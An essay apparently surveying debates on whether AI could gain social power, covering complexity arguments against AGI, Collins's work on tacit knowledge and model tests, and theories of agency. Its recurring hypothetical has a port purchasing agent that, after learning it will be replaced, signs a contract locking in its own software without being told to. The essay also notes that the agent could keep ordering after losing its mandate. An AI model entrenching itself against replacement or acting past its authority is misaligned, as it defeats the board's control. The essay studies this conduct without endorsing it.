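Simon finds two arguments in Landgrebe and Smith's work for the claim that AGI would require a full model of a complex system. The first is that a machine could be as intelligent as a person only by reproducing the brain, which is complex. The second is that the world around us is also complex, and a machine could deal with it only by modelling it.

Rapaport answers the argument from emulation by distinguishing between copying a particular thing and making another thing of the same kind. Predicting when a certain hurricane will reach the coast requires an accurate model of that storm, but a general model is enough to produce a realistic hurricane on a computer. Similarly, someone who hoped to upload her own mind might need an accurate model of that mind, but someone building an intelligent machine needs only a general one. Rapaport adds that most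 AI researchers want a machine that does what intelligent people do, by whatever means, and he quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never asked for a perfect copy. They argue that nobody can model such a system adequately at any level of exactness, even when the system is a parrot finding food in a situation it has never met before. As part of their evidence, they note that illness and drugs can impair the brain's functioning by disturbing only part of it, and infer that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system. This evidence shows that brains tolerate interference badly, but a machine built differently might not need a counterpart for every part of a brain.

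Simon also doubts that computers lack the seven features. Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, produces very complex behaviour, and the training of a network can be chaotic. Landgrebe and Smith respond that a logic system may produce output resembling that of a complex system without being one. They may be right, but power in society depends on how people respond to the output, whatever kind of system produced it.

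### Politicians have only partial models too

The argument from coping bears more directly on power, because a machine that wanted control would have to deal with a society whether or not it resembled a brain. Simon thinks the argument relies on two different meanings of "cope". If coping means doing as well as one would with a complete model, people do not cope either, as hurricanes and stock market crashes show. But a machine might cope as people do if coping only means getting by with rough and sometimes mistaken approximations. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument fails in this form, but deny making it in their book.

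It is still hard to use their work to dismiss a takeover, because no president, general or party leader has ever had a complete mathematical model of a society. Boris Yeltsin's side prevailed in 1991 without one, helped by a good guess about what would make soldiers think the coup was failing. Rapaport, following the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, argues that a model has to leave most things out to be useful, since anyone who attended to everything could never act. He says a self-driving car should be judged by whether it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers, not by whether anyone can prove it will have none. By the same standard, an AI system would need to judge people well enough to get its way against opponents who also misjudge them.

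Landgrebe and Smith reply that a politician succeeds through intelligence rather than a partial model. They use "intelligence" to mean the brain's ability to respond adequately, without preparation, to processes that nobody can model. A computer has only its model, so it has nothing else to use when events depart from that model. If they are right, human success with incomplete knowledge is no evidence that a machine could do the same.

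But they do not explain how the brain does this. They are strict materialists, so they cannot attribute it to anything non-physical, and they hold that science will never fully describe the physical process. Without such an explanation, it is hard to see why no machine could do something similar. People are also less reliable in new situations than the reply suggests. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 knew their army from the inside and still failed to win its support. Only observation can settle how often machines and people go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

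Someone could also accept that AGI is impossible but reject the fifth step, which infers that machines without human-level intelligence will lack power. The review in Astral Codex Ten mentions the view that machines already rule to some extent, through the unthinking algorithms that steer what people see and believe. Its anonymous author finds the book's premises "strong but leaky", and suggests that complexity may be a better reason to doubt that anyone can guarantee AI is safe than to doubt that anyone can build it. Engineers often build things they do not fully understand, but if nobody can model a complex system, nobody can prove in advance how such a machine will behave among people.

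Complexity makes a takeover less plausible if it depends on a machine working out the whole course of events beforehand. An AI system that tried to forecast a country's politics ten years ahead would face the same growing errors as everyone else. It would have to work as human politicians do, by trying something, watching the response and changing course.

### Chatbots and benchmarks

Landgrebe told Dormehl in 2022 that customers had asked him to build chatbots and that he had refused, "because they won't work". He may have been right about the chatbots his company could have built then, but his reason was that nobody can model this type of system properly, which would apply to later chatbots too.

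Landgrebe and Smith had earlier written that, to succeed, a machine would have to talk with a person about an open-ended variety of topics, without requiring the person to make special efforts because it is a machine. They expected useful dialogue only in highly restricted contexts. The general-purpose systems of 2025 and 2026 discuss law, illness, office quarrels and poetry in ordinary language, and can keep track of a long exchange. They come far closer to that standard than Siri and Alexa did in 2019. They still make mistakes that few people would, like the vending-machine agent that took a joke about tungsten cubes for a real order. Landgrebe and Smith count ChatGPT as narrow AI because, they argue, it can respond only to prompts that relate to its training material, though they admit that this covers a very large range.

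Chatbots work without a complete model of human conversation. Their success does not refute the thesis that such a model is unobtainable, but it does count against inferring that something will not work because nobody can model it properly. Sceptics make the same inference when they argue that AI cannot gain power over a society because it cannot fully model one.

Landgrebe and Smith believe that test scores exaggerate what the systems can do. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models scored near 80 per cent. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorisation would inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests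 rejected correct answers, which would lower scores. When SWE-bench Pro, a harder set designed to limit memorisation, was released in 2025, leading models scored roughly 23 per cent on it, but that figure does not show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

Landgrebe and Smith say that bad tests do not prove their thesis, and they accept that models have kept improving, if more modestly, on tests that resist memorisation. But they predict that constantly renewed tests will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words absent from their training material. Taken literally, this prediction has already failed, because almost any long conversation contains such sequences. It could still hold for situations that differ more deeply from anything in the training data, such as the first days of a new kind of political crisis, but Landgrebe and Smith do not say how different a situation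 would have to be.

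## Can a system learn how a society works from text?

The sociologist Harry Collins also doubts that computers understand people, but his argument does not depend on mathematics. He thinks people learn how a society works through socialisation, which means living in a community whose other members correct them. A language model learns about communities only from text. Most of Collins's examples come from his 45 years among physicists who look for gravitational waves.

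Much of what people pick up in this way is tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words. Some tacit knowledge is later written down. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe scientists who tried to build an early high-voltage laser from circuit diagrams. Their laser failed because they stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the electrode too long. Others who had spent time with a group whose laser worked copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, and could succeed without knowing why. Physicists later worked out the reason and wrote it down.

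Collective tacit knowledge is harder to write down because it belongs to a community, and in Collins's view a person gets it only by taking part in its life. A recruit can learn to salute by repeating one movement, but a greeting has to change with the situation, since the same gesture may seem friendly in one office and hostile or mad in another.

### Groups within groups

In *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016), Collins describes society as groups within groups. The speakers of a language include scientists, the scientists include physicists, and the physicists include the people who design mirror suspensions for gravitational wave detectors. Each group has its own ways of talking and working. Collins calls this the fractal model because the same basic structure appears at every scale. Groups also overlap, since a physicist may be a Hindu and a cricketer too. Collins thinks of each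 person as a combination of the groups he or she has joined.

The order in which people join social groups matters. Children first learn to speak and behave acceptably, which sociologists call primary socialisation, and only later enter specialist groups. A new clerk at the port already knows how to take an instruction and recognise a joke before her colleagues teach her which suppliers exaggerate. A language model gets writing from all these groups at once and belongs to none of them. Collins and Thorne call this exposure haphazard and argue that learning from other people requires structured exposure.

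Collins thinks moral and social judgement depend heavily on this structure. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) point out that mainstream science dominates internet text about physics, so a model that repeats common statements will usually be right. They argue that prejudice is nearly as common as respectable opinion in everyday talk, so the frequency of a view is a poor guide to whether it is acceptable. A child's own parents and teachers object when the child goes wrong, but developers have to correct a model after it has absorbed the text.

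Collins leaves open the possibility that a machine could learn as people do. In the 1990s he held that computers could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised, and in 2016 he still described fluent speech as a distant dream for real computers. Ten years later, Collins and Thorne write that the technology is on or over the threshold of fluent speech. They can imagine placing a model inside an expert community, where it would pick up understanding from conversation as Collins did. Like him, it would lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They also think that systems able to handle speech might imitate the structured socialisation of the fractal model, and they would like to test this. Their argument is about how current systems learn, while Landgrebe and Smith's covers every future computer.

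### Why physicists ignored a paper

In a study that Collins and Thorne date to 2014, Collins sent a small group of gravitational wave physicists a paper disputing that their standard detector design, which sends light through evacuated tubes, could detect the waves. A physics professor had written the paper, and one recipient praised its text and figures as clear and professional. The physicists still recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it further.

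Collins asked the physicists why, and used their answers and his own knowledge of the field to list eight reasons. They had never heard of the journal, the author, or any similar article by him. The author had little record of scientific achievement. The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of people who cited one another. The style seemed wrong in ways that were hard to specify, and the paper resembled many cranky attacks on relativity that physicists had stopped taking seriously. Collins himself added the eighth reason, that training had taught the physicists where to direct their attention.

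A program with a good database could check several of these reasons, such as the author's record and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody could say how much self-citation is too much, and admit that their own paper might fail such a test because it cites Collins so often. Other reasons depend on who is judging. An expert who has never heard of an author has reason to think the author doesn't matter, because experts have usually heard of the people who do. A newcomer can't draw that conclusion, and a model that has read almost every journal would need some other sign.

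Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar standards from written sources alone. But they think physicists would be uneasy about relying on statistics, because that would rule out every radical new idea at the start. The physicists mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. They had once seriously considered an implausible claim by Joe Weber about the sensitivity of his detectors. Collins and Thorne use the case to show that people will listen to even a wild idea from someone they respect.

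### Vaccines, cars and goats

Collins and Thorne asked language models two questions but never showed them the fringe paper, so their study does not directly compare the models with the physicists.

One question Collins and Thorne put to the models was whether vaccines cause autism. They give the number of models as 18 in the text but list 19 in their table, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Every model answered that vaccines do not cause autism, and most described the discredited 1998 study that started the belief. Collins and Thorne attribute the agreement to a settled scientific literature, to corrections that developers made afterwards, or to both. The answers show that models can report a consensus, but not whether they could have judged the 1998 study when it was new.

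The other question was a variation on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show. One of three boxes contains a car and the other two contain goats. A contestant chooses box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C and reveals a goat. The first choice had a one in three chance of being right, so box B now has a two in three chance of containing the car, and the contestant should switch. In Collins and Thorne's version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. If there is no petrol and little food, a goat may be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants a goat should keep box A, which has a two in three chance of containing one, or take the goat in box C if the rules allow it.

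Twenty models answered this version in late April 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1. All 20 advised switching to get the car. According to the paper's table, 13 did not mention the apocalypse. Claude mentioned the survivors' limited resources, but then wrote that the mathematics remained the same.

Fourteen people also replied after the researchers explained the original puzzle to them. Collins and Thorne excluded four people, two for giving no explanation and two for disputing the standard solution. The other ten all considered that a goat might now be the better prize, though some got the odds wrong.

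Collins and Thorne conclude that models seem to become cleverer largely because they absorb solutions that people have written down. They cite Colin Fraser's 2023 version of the puzzle, in which the doors are glass. ChatGPT told the contestant to switch, although the contestant could see where the car was. About a year later it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suppose that people had discussed the puzzle online or that developers had fixed the answer by hand. They expect models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two for the same reasons, but to fail again on the next new problem.

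The experiment shows a weakness in the models of April 2025, but it is limited evidence for such a general conclusion. Ten of the 20 systems came from OpenAI or Google, so the panel was less varied than its size suggests, and all 20 are now well behind the best models. The prompt also looks almost exactly like a famous puzzle and does not say what the contestant wants. A model that answers correctly today might be better, or it might have read the paper. To find out which, someone would have to keep testing new models on unpublished puzzles.

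Collins tried one unpublished variation. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, so that a contestant could tell where they were. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne say it remains a puzzle how it did so. It may have adapted the published discussion of glass doors, but much of human judgement also consists of adapting known solutions to unfamiliar cases.

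Collins and colleagues report a failure closer to their physicists' skill. They told a panel of models that LIGO, the American gravitational wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10, and asked for an article about it. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that LIGO could not have identified such a heavy system. Some might have found the errors if asked to check the claim, but an experienced physicist would have objected without being asked.

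### Thirteen kinds of failure

In June 2026 Collins, Thorne and two colleagues published a classification of 13 kinds of failure in language models. Three concern reflexivity, the ability to assess one's own knowledge before making a claim. Four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The classification traces all 13 to the sources of the models' information.

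Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes a "response imperative", a system's tendency to answer whether or not it has a reliable basis. The researchers use "classroom sensibility" for what people learn at school about when evidence is sufficient and when to admit that they don't know. They also worry that whoever trains or modifies a model can shape its answers for political or commercial ends.

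The researchers give an example of each kind of failure, which shows that some model once failed that way, but not how often models do or whether newer ones still do. The technical mistakes probably vary most between model versions, since developers can correct them one at a time. The argument about sources should hold for longer, because developers still begin by training models on text. However, it applies less well to models with long practice at tasks.

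Collins and colleagues illustrated the worry about outside influence with GPT-5.1. They gave it ten papers from viXra, an online archive of unorthodox physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Two physicists gave the ordinary version marks between 6 and 10 out of 10 on questions such as whether gravitational waves exist, and gave the altered version marks near zero. The low marks show that the person who sets up a system can easily change whom it trusts. Because GPT-5.1 was following instructions, they don't show that it could not recognise fringe science. Someone at the port who marked a forged set of minutes as authoritative might mislead the purchasing agent in the same way.

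### The case for learning from text

Text contains much that was once private or tacit. Politicians write memoirs, courts publish testimony, and historians print letters whose authors expected nobody else to read them. Officers told Naunihal Singh why they had joined or opposed a coup, and anyone can now read his account. Collins's own example is now in text too, so a model can learn his eight reasons for ignoring a paper. However, people usually write after the events and often leave out what embarrasses them. A system that learned from such sources would know more about past conspiracies than current ones.

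Collins's own research supplies another argument. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, hold that a person can fully understand a practice without doing it, through immersion in the language of the people who do. They call this interactional expertise. Collins acquired it in gravitational wave physics, and has twice passed a test that required him to answer questions as a physicist in that field would. Another example is Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. They admit that Sacks had other purposes and is not a reliable source on this point. They call the strongest form of the idea a bold conjecture, and now think they may have to modify it because of some conditions present from birth.

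If they are right, a system could understand politics without having a body or a career in politics. But they use "language" to mean conversation within a community, which is full of tacit knowledge, rather than a collection of sentences. They also think a person who learned only the language would gradually lose touch with it without regular contact with people who practise the skill. A model that stopped learning when its training ended would be in a similar position.

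AI agents now have access to some of this conversation. Collins and Thorne treat emails and text messages as a continuation of spoken discussion between people who already know one another face to face. The port's purchasing agent reads such messages every day. It can see which manager always gets a quick reply and which supplier the staff complain about, information that isn't on the internet. Collins and Thorne's objection that experts do not invite models to their discussions is therefore weaker for this agent than for a chatbot, though the agent still misses what people say in person.

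Developers also correct models. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and an algorithm makes the preferred kind more likely. Collins and Thorne themselves call such human input "retrospective socialisation". Like a parent's correction, it indicates which behaviour is acceptable. But a rater usually judges an isolated answer to a stranger, whereas a clerk who insults a supplier has to deal with the supplier and her colleagues again the next day.

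Some of the disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" means. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire it in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense of implicitly represented rules that affect what a system does. A model might have such a rule about when subordinates obey, even though no programmer wrote one. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) contrasts this view with that of Collins and Thorne, and agrees with them that collective tacit knowledge is held by communities. Both views could be true, because a model could contain implicit rules about a community without being a member, but those rules would go out of date as the community changed.

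### An experiment on social concepts

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic test of how well language models can pass concepts to one another. One model labels a set of texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees the labelled texts and writes a rule meant to reproduce the labels. The researchers then apply the first model's instruction and the second model's rule to new texts and measure how closely the labels agree.

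Spangher and colleagues tested 1,270 concepts on 14 models of different sizes to see whether more capable models did better. The models already met the researchers' standard on 321 concepts, and results on another 884 were still improving with capability. On the remaining 65, results levelled off below the standard, and even GPT-5.6, a far stronger model, did not reach it. About 15 of these 65 concepts (23 per cent) involved awareness of identity and social groups, including a community's in-jokes. Spangher and colleagues connect this result to Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge.

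Most of these concepts do not seem especially obscure to people. The researchers found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 76 per cent of those. Showing the second model 90 labelled texts instead of 30 did not help. Training after the text stage improved results for these 65 concepts by only 0.008 on the researchers' scale, compared with about 0.035 for the other concepts. This counts against the hope that human feedback, as developers now use it, will supply what is missing from text.

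The experiment supports Collins only in part. It tests whether a model can recover a concept and state it as a rule, and a person with excellent tacit knowledge might fail that test too. Spangher and colleagues also had the models pass on examples, with little success, and found that their largest models agreed with one another least about these concepts, which suggests that the models lack a common understanding of them. But the concepts come from fields such as humour, news and the review of scientific papers, and the experiment did not test whether a model can tell who is loyal to whom in an organisation.

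### Knowing about power and knowing how to use it

Collins and Evans distinguish understanding a practice, which a person shows in conversation, from being able to do it. A system understands power if it can explain why a coup failed or what a board may lawfully do. It knows how to exercise power if it can judge which officer will keep his promise and act successfully on that judgement.

Collins's evidence gives little reason to doubt that a model can know about power. Much of political history is in print, and Collins and Thorne expect models to answer well on subjects that people have written a lot about and largely agree on. They think models are becoming better than humans at the work of a librarian.

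His work on physicists bears more directly on knowing how to exercise power. The physicists had to decide whether an unfamiliar person deserved their attention, using standards they had mostly learned from colleagues. A politician who is warned about a rival has to make a similar judgment about the source. The study shows how people acquired this ability, but it doesn't rule out other ways of acquiring it. Neither the vaccine question nor the apocalypse puzzle required a model to decide whom to trust. Theory-of-mind tests are meant to measure a separate ability, inferring people's beliefs and intentions.

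Understanding is also closer to practice in politics and management than in building a laser, because a committee does most of its work by talking, while a laser builder has to physically connect the parts. Collins observed meetings at which officials of the US National Science Foundation made decisions about gravitational wave research. The officials did no experiments or calculations there, and he regards interactional expertise as the main skill of people who manage such projects. If a machine could acquire that skill, it would have much of what a manager needs, although it would still need the other committee members to listen to it.

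The purchasing agent could also misjudge a board member because nobody had written down what she promised the mayor. A human manager who had seen only the same emails might make the same mistake, and access to meetings would help them both. That access would help the agent much less if it heard her hesitate and mistook her hesitation for agreement.

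## What makes something an agent, and do AI systems qualify?

Someone could accept that a language model knows a great deal about boards, suppliers and coups but deny that it ever acts on this knowledge. On that view, the port's purchasing agent places orders only in the sense that a vending machine sells drinks. Philosophers disagree about what more it takes to act, and their conditions range from ones that a bacterium meets to ones that only people clearly meet.

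One case makes the theories easier to compare. Suppose the purchasing agent reads that the board has voted to replace it, and the next day it signs the three-year contract that works only with its own software. It writes in its working notes that it signed because changing systems in winter could interrupt the fuel supply. Its instructions allowed it to sign, but nobody told it to. Was signing the contract something the agent did, or just something that happened in the port's computers?

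### Beliefs and desires that cause actions

A person acts when she walks down the stairs, but not when she falls down them. In Donald Davidson's influential account of this difference, a person acts for a reason when a belief and a "pro-attitude", such as a desire, together cause what she does (Fourie 2026, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*). For example, a manager might sign a contract because she wants to keep a port supplied and believes the contract will achieve this.

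The best argument for this view is that a person can have a reason without acting on it. The manager might also want to please the supplier, who is her cousin, and signing the contract would do that equally well. She signed it to secure the fuel only if her wish to secure the fuel led her to sign.

The same problem arises with the purchasing agent's notes, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any purchase. Engineers could test the notes by running copies of the agent in a simulation and telling some of them that a winter change would be safe. If those copies did not sign, the information about winter probably helped cause the original agent to sign. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition along these lines, counting a system as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its decisions affected the world differently, whether or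 not it experiences anything.

But would the information about winter be a belief? *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changed the model's behaviour. The representation is at least similar to a belief, since it reflects the state of the board and affects what the model does. Freire and colleagues still find no strong evidence that language models have the kind of intentionality people attribute to them.

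It is harder to say whether the agent desires anything. Its instruction to keep the port supplied has some of the effects of a desire, but Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems only operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. That description fits a factory robot better than a language model trained by practising tasks, because such training can strengthen methods that nobody programmed. Davidson's condition also concerns what a desire causes, regardless of its origin.

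His theory gives no clear answer about the contract, because people who agree on everything the purchasing agent does may still disagree about whether it has beliefs and desires. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) calls this dependence on mental states a significant shortcoming, because AI systems visibly behave like agents.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett observed that the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is often to suppose that it wants to protect its queen and believes that a bishop is in danger. Working out the move from the computer's circuits would be too slow. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and he applied it to people and animals as well as machines.

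The intentional stance would be of little use if it fitted everything. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that supposing a pocket calculator wants to get sums right doesn't help us predict what it will do, because there is no state it keeps seeking or restoring. He also thinks that goals in this minimal sense are real patterns in behaviour, not just ideas in the observer's mind.

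Critics reply that people see purposes almost everywhere. Freire and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which people watched a film of moving triangles and other shapes and described a story of pursuit, fear and escape. They add that as AI systems get better at conversation, this illusion may simply grow stronger. However, the shapes would follow the same path whatever anyone put in front of them. If the port's director blocked the contract and the purchasing agent then looked for another way to secure winter fuel, we could have predicted this new behavior by assuming that it had a goal. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly suggests that we have more reason to call a system an agent if it adapts to many different environments in pursuit of coherent goals.

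By this standard, the purchasing agent probably acted when it signed the contract, though one purchase is not enough evidence to be sure. Dennett's approach does not settle whether the agent understood the contract as a manager would, or whether anyone could fairly blame it.

### A living system with its own needs

Other philosophers think agency begins with life. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use three conditions for agency. An agent must produce or sustain itself as something separate from its surroundings, some things must be good or bad for it because they affect its survival, and it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings.

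A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water around it. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. It also moves itself towards the sugar. By contrast, a patient whom a nurse turns over in bed benefits from the movement but does not perform it.

This account is appealing because it explains where goals come from. A thermostat has a target temperature only because someone set it, but nobody assigned the bacterium the goal of staying alive. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models don't meet the conditions about self-maintenance and survival, because people keep the models running and an external measure of error drives their training. They compare a bare language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to leave himself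 notes.

Barandiaran and Almendros are less firm about the third condition. A chatbot acts only when prompted, but they accept that memory, planning and tools can make a model more of a source of its own activity. In the contract case, the purchasing agent partly meets this condition, since nobody told it to respond to the board's vote. It still fails the other two, because nothing in it would starve or decay if the port ran out of diesel.

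Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that philosophers who think the mind processes representations could easily count language models as agents. For example, a person might take an umbrella because she has read that it will rain and knows what umbrellas are for, and a language model can make the same inference. The dispute is therefore partly about whether agency depends on how a system reasons or on how it stays in existence.

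AI systems could still cause harm even if life is necessary for agency. This account counts a bacterium as an agent but not the purchasing agent, even though only the purchasing agent can sign a contract. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves warn against dismissing the risks of language models on the ground that there is no real intelligence behind them.

### Commitment and answerability

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, sets a condition that concerns responsibility. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues in five steps:

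1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to it, and the ability to take its actions as its own.
3. Having this kind of agency is what free will amounts to, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems like today's language models have neither the thoughts nor the ability.
5. Therefore they are not morally responsible for anything.

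He gives the example of a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. She has not committed herself to anything, so we do not blame her as we would someone who deliberately lied. His other example is a thermometer that reads 22°C, which seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake.

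The paper's title refers to how a program usually picks each word of a model's text, which is by drawing at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose that together these draws give the purchasing agent a 70 per cent chance of signing the contract and a 30 per cent chance of waiting. Out of ten copies in the same situation, about seven would sign. Keshet argues that the copies differ by chance rather than by choice, because none of them committed itself to signing.

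He is right that randomness does not create an agent, but it doesn't rule one out either, since the question is why signing had a 70 per cent chance. Developers can also remove the randomness by setting the program to take the most probable word every time, but that doesn't settle whether it responds to reasons.

Keshet replies to followers of Dennett that treating a system as if it had beliefs helps us predict it but does not make those beliefs mean anything to the system. Others might object that free will needs only the right kind of causes, including sensitivity to reasons. Keshet accepts this but thinks that statistical patterns drive the models' behaviour and that the models never recognise reasons as reasons. He also denies that writing good moral arguments makes a model a moral agent, because it might argue in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justify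 breaking them, with no ability to reconcile the two.

The remaining objection comes from functionalists, who think a state is a belief because of its causal role, not because of what it is made of. Keshet answers that producing the same outputs from the same inputs would not show that a system's states mean anything to it. This is his weakest reply, because functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. If a state inside the purchasing agent played the whole causal role of a belief, Keshet would have to explain what was still missing, but he mostly just repeats that something is missing.

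His description of training is also incomplete. He writes that developers train these models to predict text and use random sampling only afterwards. When developers train models on tasks, however, the models usually generate attempts by random sampling and learn from the ones that succeed. This weakens his inference that a model's competence comes only from statistical patterns in language, though it doesn't show that a model can make commitments.

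Keshet concludes that the port authority, its staff or the developers may be responsible for the contract, but the purchasing agent is not. He does not claim that this makes the contract less binding.

### Agency by degrees

Dung thinks that no single condition serves every purpose people have for the concept of agency. He proposes five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). A system can score high on one and low on another, so it may make no sense to ask which of two systems is more of an agent overall.

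On Dung's account, ChatGPT had little autonomy when he wrote, because it acted only when prompted, and no efficacy without extra tools, because it only produced text for people to use. The purchasing agent has more of both, since it responds to events at the port and spends money. Intentionality is harder for it to achieve. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them. He does not require consciousness, though he admits that this is controversial.

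Dung's measure of efficacy gives a system a high score if it can change the physical world without human help, so it suits robots better than politicians. He gives a low score to people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, yet someone with that condition could run a company. A measure of agency for social life would have to count the ability to get other people to act, which is how the purchasing agent gets diesel delivered.

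In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin argues that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learns. In supervised learning, an algorithm compares each output with a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, it rewards the results of a series of outputs, so the system can learn to do something now because of what it makes possible later. Suppose ordering diesel today earns the purchasing agent 5 points, while asking for a second quotation earns no points today but allows an order worth 8 points tomorrow. A system that learns from the total can learn to ask for the quotation. Butlin counts systems that learn this way as agents, but not supervised systems.

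Language models complicate this distinction because developers use both methods on the same model. Learning to predict text resembles supervised learning, while practice at long tasks is often reinforcement learning. By Butlin's criterion, the more reinforcement learning influences what a model does, the stronger the case for calling it an agent. Dung reports that Butlin also thinks reinforcement learning systems act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to choose actions. Dung considers this test too easy because it doesn't require the ability to reflect on reasons.

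*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science and extracts four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It then profiles four systems on these dimensions: AlphaGo, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo's self-driving car. On this account, an agent doesn't need human-like mental states, since a robot can cross a room successfully without human-like beliefs about it. The profiles are meant to help regulators match supervision to each system, and are more useful for that than a yes-or-no answer about whether the system is an agent.

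### The same contract under each theory

The purchasing agent's behaviour is identical in every row of this table.

| Theory | What an agent needs | Did the purchasing agent act when it signed the contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and desire | A belief and a desire that together cause the action | Unclear. Its information about winter may have caused the purchase, but philosophers disagree about whether it has beliefs or desires. |
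| Intentional stance | Behaviour that people predict better by attributing goals and beliefs to the system | Probably, especially if it tries another way to secure the fuel when someone blocks the contract. |
| Embodied autonomy | Self-maintenance, needs that come from its own survival, and activity that starts with it | No. It partly meets the last condition but not the others. |
| Commitment | Thoughts that mean something to it, and the ability to take its actions as its own | No. Responsibility for the contract lies with people and institutions. |
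| Learning from consequences | Training that makes it sensitive to what its outputs make possible later | Yes, if practice at long tasks taught it to secure supplies in this way. |
| Dung's five dimensions | No single threshold | Partly. It has goals and can plan, but it may not be able to reflect on its reasons. |
| Profile for regulators | No single threshold | To a large extent. It chose a purchase without step-by-step direction, though only in one area of work. |

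The disagreement would remain even if engineers knew exactly how the software worked. Barandiaran and Almendros could learn that the purchasing agent plans very well and still deny that it is an agent, because they think it lacks something other than planning. New evidence could, however, change whether it counts as an agent under the intentional stance or Butlin's theory.

### Promises, offices and joint plans

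Acting in a society involves more than causing things to happen. When the purchasing agent emails a supplier that payment will arrive on Friday, the supplier relies on the promise because the port authority is responsible for keeping it. If the money does not arrive, the supplier will complain to the authority, which a court could order to pay.

Fourie separates legal personhood, the ability to have rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to create, change or end them by acting. A newborn baby is a legal person but cannot sign a contract. The purchasing agent is almost the reverse, because it has no rights or duties itself but its emails may create duties for the port authority.

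Holding an office depends on other people's acceptance, as with Searle's status functions. The purchasing agent could do all the work of a purchasing manager while the port's director remained the only person with authority to buy. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, João Dias Ferreira (2026), who works at Wyrde AI, distinguishes the mandate to act for someone from the power to keep a system running. The board can withdraw the purchasing agent's mandate, but it may be the vendor who can switch the agent off. If the vendor delayed, the agent could keep sending orders after losing the authority to do so.

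Being accountable also means responding to criticism. A human manager who signed the contract might have to explain herself to the board, apologise and accept dismissal. The purchasing agent can write an explanation and an apology, and engineers can alter it so it does not repeat the mistake. Keshet would deny that this makes it answerable, since it never took the decision as its own. But the board could still get much of what it wants from accountability, such as a record of the decision and better purchases in future.

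Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to act together. As Fourie summarises them, Searle thinks people who act jointly have "we-intentions" that do not reduce to what each person intends. Michael Bratman thinks it is enough that their individual plans interlock in the right way, and Margaret Gilbert thinks they must jointly commit themselves. Bratman's conditions are the easiest for an AI system to meet. If the purchasing agent and a warehouse manager each adjusted their plans to the other's so that the fuel arrived on time, they might be acting jointly, as long as the agent's plans count as intentions. Under Gilbert's view, the agent would have to be able to commit itself, which Keshet denies it can do.

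### Agents without a single human mind

Companies and governments already make promises, own property and go to court. Peter French argued that a corporation is an agent because its organisation chart and decision-making rules turn the actions of many individuals into a corporate decision.

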